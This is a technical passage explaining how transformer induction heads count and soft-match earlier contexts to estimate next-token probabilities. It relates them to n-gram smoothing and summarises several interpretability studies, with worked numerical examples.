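Matching on more tokens reduces the number of candidates but often leaves several. Suppose a story contains "opened the door" twice and "opened the window" once, and the text now ends in "opened the". A head that matches two tokens finds three full matches, two at "door" and one at "window".

If these matches score high enough, softmax divides the attention equally among them, so the head's output gives "door" twice the weight of "window". Because attention takes an average, the head estimates how often each token has followed the current context without a separate counting step.

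In a standard model, these shares become probabilities only after passing through the OV circuit, with its copying strength $\gamma$, and the final softmax. With $\gamma = 6$, as in the earlier worked example, "door" gets a logit of 4 and "window" a logit of 2. If no other token competes, "door" then has a probability of 0.88, compared with its share of 0.67, so strong copying exaggerates the majority. With $\gamma = 2$ the probability would be 0.66, which is close to the share, but a share of 0.9 would give a probability of only 0.83. Matching the shares exactly would require the logarithm of each share, which the OV circuit can't compute because it is linear.

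### Counting in Markov chains

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* reports that small trained models learn to count in this way. The researchers trained two-layer attention-only transformers on order-1 Markov chains with two or three possible tokens. Each text again had its own table of transition probabilities, this time drawn uniformly at random from all possible tables.

For such chains the best possible estimate is almost a plain count. If token $i$ has appeared $N_i$ times with a token after it, and $j$ came next $N_{ij}$ times, the estimate is

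$$\frac{N_{ij} + 1}{N_i + S}$$

where $S$ is the number of possible tokens. Suppose there are three tokens, and the current one was followed three times by the second token and once by the third. Plain counting gives 0, 3/4 and 1/4, while the best estimate is 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. The two converge as the text gets longer.

The researchers compared the model's predictions with three simple strategies: treating all tokens as equally likely, using each token's overall frequency in the text, and using how often each token had followed the current one. The fully trained model's predictions were closest to those of the third strategy, and its loss was close to the best possible. Its attention maps matched the standard two-head circuit. The paper calls these heads statistical induction heads. A one-layer model failed to learn the task.

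*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) objects that the original study assumed unlimited training data and didn't explore how robust the models were to a change in the distribution of chains. The original study did train some models on other kinds of chain, but tested them on the usual kind.

Plain counting is weakest when matches are rare. A token that has not yet followed the current context gets a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite if it appears. With no match, the estimate is 0/0, so *What One Cannot, Two Can* has to assume at least one match. Longer contexts make the problem worse because there are many more possible contexts and each appears less often.

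### Partial matches and the start token

An attention head with finite scores doesn't count only full matches. D'Angelo and colleagues worked out what it predicts instead, using the two-layer circuit described earlier, in which $k$ copying heads supply the context for one matching head. For a match on up to $k$ tokens, the probability of token $m$ is

$$P(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/S + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M(m)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M}, \qquad \beta_M = \sum_{r \in M} \beta_r$$

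The terms are as follows:

- $M$ is a pattern of agreement. It lists which of the $k$ tokens before an earlier position are the same as the corresponding tokens at the end of the text. The sums run over every pattern, including the empty one, where nothing agrees.
- $N_M$ is the number of earlier positions with exactly that pattern, and $N_M(m)$ is the number of those that hold token $m$.
- $\beta_r$ is the matching strength for the $r$-th most recent token.
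- $\kappa$ is the score of the START token. Without START, both terms with $\kappa$ disappear.

The formula is softmax attention with the positions grouped by pattern. A position that agrees in the places listed in $M$ has a score of $\beta_M$, so its weight is $e^{\beta_M}$. If all the matching strengths equal $\beta$, each additional matching token multiplies the weight by $e^{\beta}$. START is again an equal mixture of all tokens, so it adds $e^{\kappa}/S$ to each one. As in the earlier worked example, the model uses the attention-weighted tokens directly as probabilities.

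### A worked case

Take $k = 2$ and three possible tokens, a, b and c. The text so far contains ten positions to compare with the current context:

- one full match, at c
- three half matches, all at a
- six positions where neither token matches, two each at a, b and c

If each matching token multiplies the weight by 4, the full match has a weight of 16, each half match has 4, and each of the others has 1. The totals are $3 \times 4 + 2 = 14$ for a, 2 for b and $16 + 2 = 18$ for c, out of 34. So c is the most likely token, with a probability of 18/34, but token a still has a probability of 14/34, mostly from its three half matches.

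With a factor of 100 instead of 4, the full match has a weight of 10,000 and each half match has a weight of 100. The probability of c rises to about 0.97, close to the result of counting only full matches. With a factor of 1, matching has no effect, so each token's predicted probability is its frequency among the ten positions.

A START token with $e^{\kappa} = 3$ adds 1 to each token's total. With a factor of 4, the probabilities become 15/37, 3/37 and 19/37. They change little because 1 is only a sixteenth of the weight of a full match. For START to have the effect of one extra full match for every token, it must add the weight of a full match to each total, which is 10,000 when the factor is 100.

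| Factor per matching token | START adds to each token | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | – | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 100 | – | 0.03 | < 0.001 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last row is close to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which comes from adding one to each token's count of full matches.

A START token with a small value vector, as in the models of Elhage and colleagues, can also make predictions less confident. In the "door" example with $\gamma = 6$, if START took half of the attention, the gap between the two logits would fall from 2 to 1 and the probability of "door" from 0.88 to 0.73.

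### The link with older language models

Before neural networks, language models predicted words from counts of short sequences, and they faced the same shortage of full matches. Researchers developed several methods, known as smoothing, that shift some probability to words not yet seen in a given context. D'Angelo and colleagues relate their formula to three of these methods.

Additive smoothing adds a constant $\alpha$ to every count. START does this if $\kappa = k\beta + \ln(\alpha S)$ and $\beta$ is very large, as in the last row of the table.

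Jelinek–Mercer smoothing mixes predictions from contexts of different lengths, with fixed weights. The attention formula can also be written as a mixture. If each matching token multiplies the weight by $w$ and there is no START,

$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{M} (w-1)^{|M|}\, K_M(m)}{\sum_{M} (w-1)^{|M|}\, K_M}$$

where $|M|$ is the number of places in the pattern and $K_M$ counts the positions that agree in *at least* those places.

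In the worked case with $w = 4$, all ten positions match the empty pattern. The two one-place patterns have five matches in total, because the full match counts once for each, and the two-place pattern has one. Multiplying these counts by 1, 3 and 9 gives 10, 15 and 9, which again add up to 34. The prediction therefore gives 29% of the weight to overall frequency, 44% to one-token matching and 26% to two-token matching.

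These weights depend on the text, unlike those in Jelinek–Mercer smoothing. Without the full match, the two-token part would get no weight and the other two parts would get half each. This resembles a third method, Katz back-off, which uses a shorter context when the longer one has no matches, except that attention shifts gradually between the longer and shorter contexts.

Both classical methods shorten the context by dropping the oldest token first. Attention can also count a position where only the older token matches. If the matching strengths are equal, it gives that position as much weight as one where only the most recent token matches, which would often be a mistake in real text.

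### What trained models learned

D'Angelo and colleagues tested whether training produces this behaviour, using order-2 chains with five tokens. They compared three kinds of two-layer model: the hand-built circuit, a model with the same simplified architecture but trained weights, and a standard transformer with an MLP and a 64-dimensional residual stream. They measured how far each model's predictions were from the true probabilities.

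In the first kind of chain, each of the 25 possible two-token contexts had its own independent probabilities. Adding one to each count is then the best rule, and partial matches contain no information about the next token.

Without START, the hand-built circuit with $\beta = 100$ behaved like plain counting and did badly on short texts. It came close to the best rule when the researchers set $\beta$ by an approximate formula:

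$$\beta \approx \ln\left(1 + \frac{S}{\left(1 + \dfrac{\alpha S^{k+1}}{T-k-1}\right)^{1/k} - 1}\right)$$

where $T$ is the length of the text. For $\alpha = 1$, each matching token should multiply the weight by about 8 in a text of 64 tokens and by about 85 in one of 1,024. The circuit can afford to be stricter in a longer text because it has more full matches to use. In a short text, the partial matches are useful because together they add something to every token's total, much as START would.

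With START, the circuit was close to the best rule even at $\beta = 100$. The trained models also came close in both settings. They spread their attention over partial matches when START was absent, and attended to full matches and START when it was present.

In the second kind of chain, partial matches were informative because contexts that ended in the same token had similar next-token probabilities, as "opened the" and "closed the" might in English. The three kinds of model predicted about equally well and beat every additive rule. They attended to partial matches even when they could attend to START instead. The hand-built circuit had only two trainable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, so soft matching seems to explain nearly all of what the full models had learned. In the simplified models, $\beta_1$ was larger than $\beta_2$, so a match on the most recent token counted for more. This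 makes sense for these chains, although the paper doesn't prove it is optimal.

The additive rules are a weak baseline for the second kind of chain because they ignore shorter contexts. Beating this baseline shows that the models use partial matches, but not that they use them as well as possible. The best predictor for these chains has no simple formula.

Some of the test conditions also favoured the circuit. The researchers fixed START's embedding to an equal mixture of tokens, and one of the trained models they examined in detail began training with copying heads already in its first layer. The theory covers only two-layer attention-only models, and the researchers left deeper models and natural text to later work.

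### Average or latest?

Averaging is a good rule when the probabilities stay the same throughout a text. Suppose "opened the" is followed by "door" 70% of the time and by one other word the rest of the time. A model that has seen enough examples to predict the most frequent continuation will be right 70% of the time. A model that copies whatever followed the latest match will be right only when two independent continuations agree, which happens $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time.

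The latest match is better when the facts change. If a program sets a variable to 3 twice and then to 5, a model predicting the variable's current value should ignore the earlier matches.

A head can do either, or something in between, depending on how much its score varies with position. If each match gets twice the weight of the one before it, the three values get weights of 1, 2 and 4, so 5 gets 4/7 of the head's attention. With equal weights, it would get 1/3. Some of the theoretical results described earlier define induction by the latest match, so they require a very strong preference for later positions.

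### How heads in a language model choose

In a language model, different induction heads can follow different rules. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, examined a group of induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III*, repeated seven times, and looked at which repetition each head attended to:

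| Head | Where it attended |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the latest repetition |
| 4 | All repetitions about equally |
| 6 | Mostly the first repetition |
| 7 | All repetitions, including tokens around the expected one |

Every repetition had the same continuation, so these preferences did not affect which token the heads copied. They would matter in a text where the continuations differed.

In a second test, the researchers scrambled the words of the third repetition. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. A head that matched only one token would have kept attending to it, because each token still appeared there with another token after it.

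They then made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each three times in a mixed order. Most of the heads preferred tokens from earlier copies of the same version. Head 7 attended evenly at first and became selective only after three presentations, which Saanum and Schulz suggest is a form of learning, perhaps driven by prediction errors. At least part of this change has a simpler explanation, because a head can't prefer an earlier copy of a version that has not yet appeared. Matching on two or more tokens would also explain why the heads ignored the scrambled repetition. These are attention patterns for variations on one phrase, so they don't show why the heads differ.

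### Static and adaptive heads

In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Schulz and two other researchers looked for the source of this selectivity. They put eight random tokens in four different orders, repeated each order eight times, and shuffled the repetitions to make a sequence of 256 tokens. A token could therefore have several different successors, and the model had to identify the current order to predict the right one.

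Every model tested had some induction heads that learned to attend to successors from the correct order. These adaptive heads were in later layers than the static heads, which attended to successors from any order. A harder version of the task, in which the orders followed repeating patterns, gave similar results.

The researchers found other heads whose outputs indicated whether the current block of tokens had the same order as the block before it. For some of these heads, a simple classifier could determine this from the output with more than 90% accuracy. One of them, head 4 in layer 13 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, looked like an ordinary previous-token head.

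When they removed that head, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost its preference for those from the correct order. This is surprising if the removed head only labeled each position with the token before it. The researchers suggest that chains of such heads pass information forward from more distant tokens, like the previous-token heads in series described in the last section. Other previous-token heads presumably still supplied the basic labels.

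Removing all the heads that encoded the order sharply reduced the model's accuracy, while removing the same number of other heads reduced it much less. Adaptive heads also appeared in four other models from the Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen families.

A test on ordinary language used 16 sentences, each in two versions. In one, the writer visits San Antonio and sees the Alamo, then visits San Francisco and sees the Golden Gate Bridge. The text ends with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". An adaptive head in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head in layer 2 attended about equally to both.

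Matching a longer string of tokens can't explain this choice, because "liked San" doesn't appear earlier. The head must use some link between the Alamo and San Antonio, either from the text or from the model's general knowledge. The removal experiments used only random tokens, so they don't show that the same supporting heads provide this link.

### Competing successors across whole models

The preferences of individual heads could cancel out in a model's final prediction. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether they do in four transformers with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three fully or partly recurrent models. They repeated one token up to 40 times, each time followed by a different random token, and measured the probability of each successor at the end. They averaged over 5,000 random prompts to remove the effect of the particular tokens.

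All seven models gave extra probability to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the repeated token, but they did not spread it equally among them. Mistral gave more to successors that appeared late in the prompt, while Falcon-Mamba, one of the recurrent models, gave more to early ones. Gemma gave the most to those in the middle when there were few repetitions, and to those nearer the end when there were more. So none of these three models simply averaged over the matches.

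A second experiment placed five three-token sequences far apart in random text. The sequences shared a middle token but had different first and last tokens. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one sequence, so that sequence matched both tokens and the other four matched only the second. The transformers mostly ranked that sequence's last token highest, with smaller peaks for the other four sequences' last tokens, as soft matching would predict.

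The researchers then removed the strongest induction heads from each transformer. In 13 of 16 comparisons in the first experiment, this reduced the average probability of the successors more than removing random heads did. In the second experiment, it often made the transformers worse at separating the correct last token from the other four.

### Selecting a rule instead of a match

In all these cases the candidates are tokens that followed something similar. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) studied models that instead have to choose how far back to look. Each token in their texts depends on a single earlier token, one, two or three positions back. This distance is fixed within a text but varies between texts, so the model has to infer it from the text. The transition probabilities are the same in every text, so the model can store them in its weights.

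They built a three-layer attention-only transformer that does this:

1. At every position, the first layer compares the tokens at each possible distance by how well they predict the current token. If the current token has a probability of 0.6 after the token one back, and 0.2 after each of the other two, the attention weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.
2. One position is weak evidence, so the second layer collects these weights from the whole text.
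3. The third layer averages the evidence for each distance and attends to the token at the distance with the highest average. The output layer then applies the stored transition probabilities to that token.

In the last step, the attention weight for distance $d$ is proportional to $e^{\beta \bar{p}_d}$, where $\bar{p}_d$ is the average evidence for that distance. The researchers set $\beta = 100$, so averages of 0.40 and 0.31 would give the first distance about 8,000 times the weight of the second.

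Trained three-layer transformers predicted as well as this construction when both had enough heads, and their first and third layers had nearly identical attention maps. Two-layer models failed with every combination of heads the researchers tried, and models with more than three layers did no better than those with three. With only one head in the second layer, trained models usually did better than the construction, apparently by combining the evidence in a way the researchers couldn't interpret. The researchers proved that the correct distance always gets the highest average for two distances and some other special cases, but they have no general proof.

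D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion call the last head a selective induction head and describe it as a generalisation of the standard one. The name is a little misleading, because the head uses evidence from the whole text to select how far back to copy from, rather than searching for an earlier copy of the current token. A circuit of this kind might also control when the latest match outweighs the average, but the experiments used only small models and artificial sequences.
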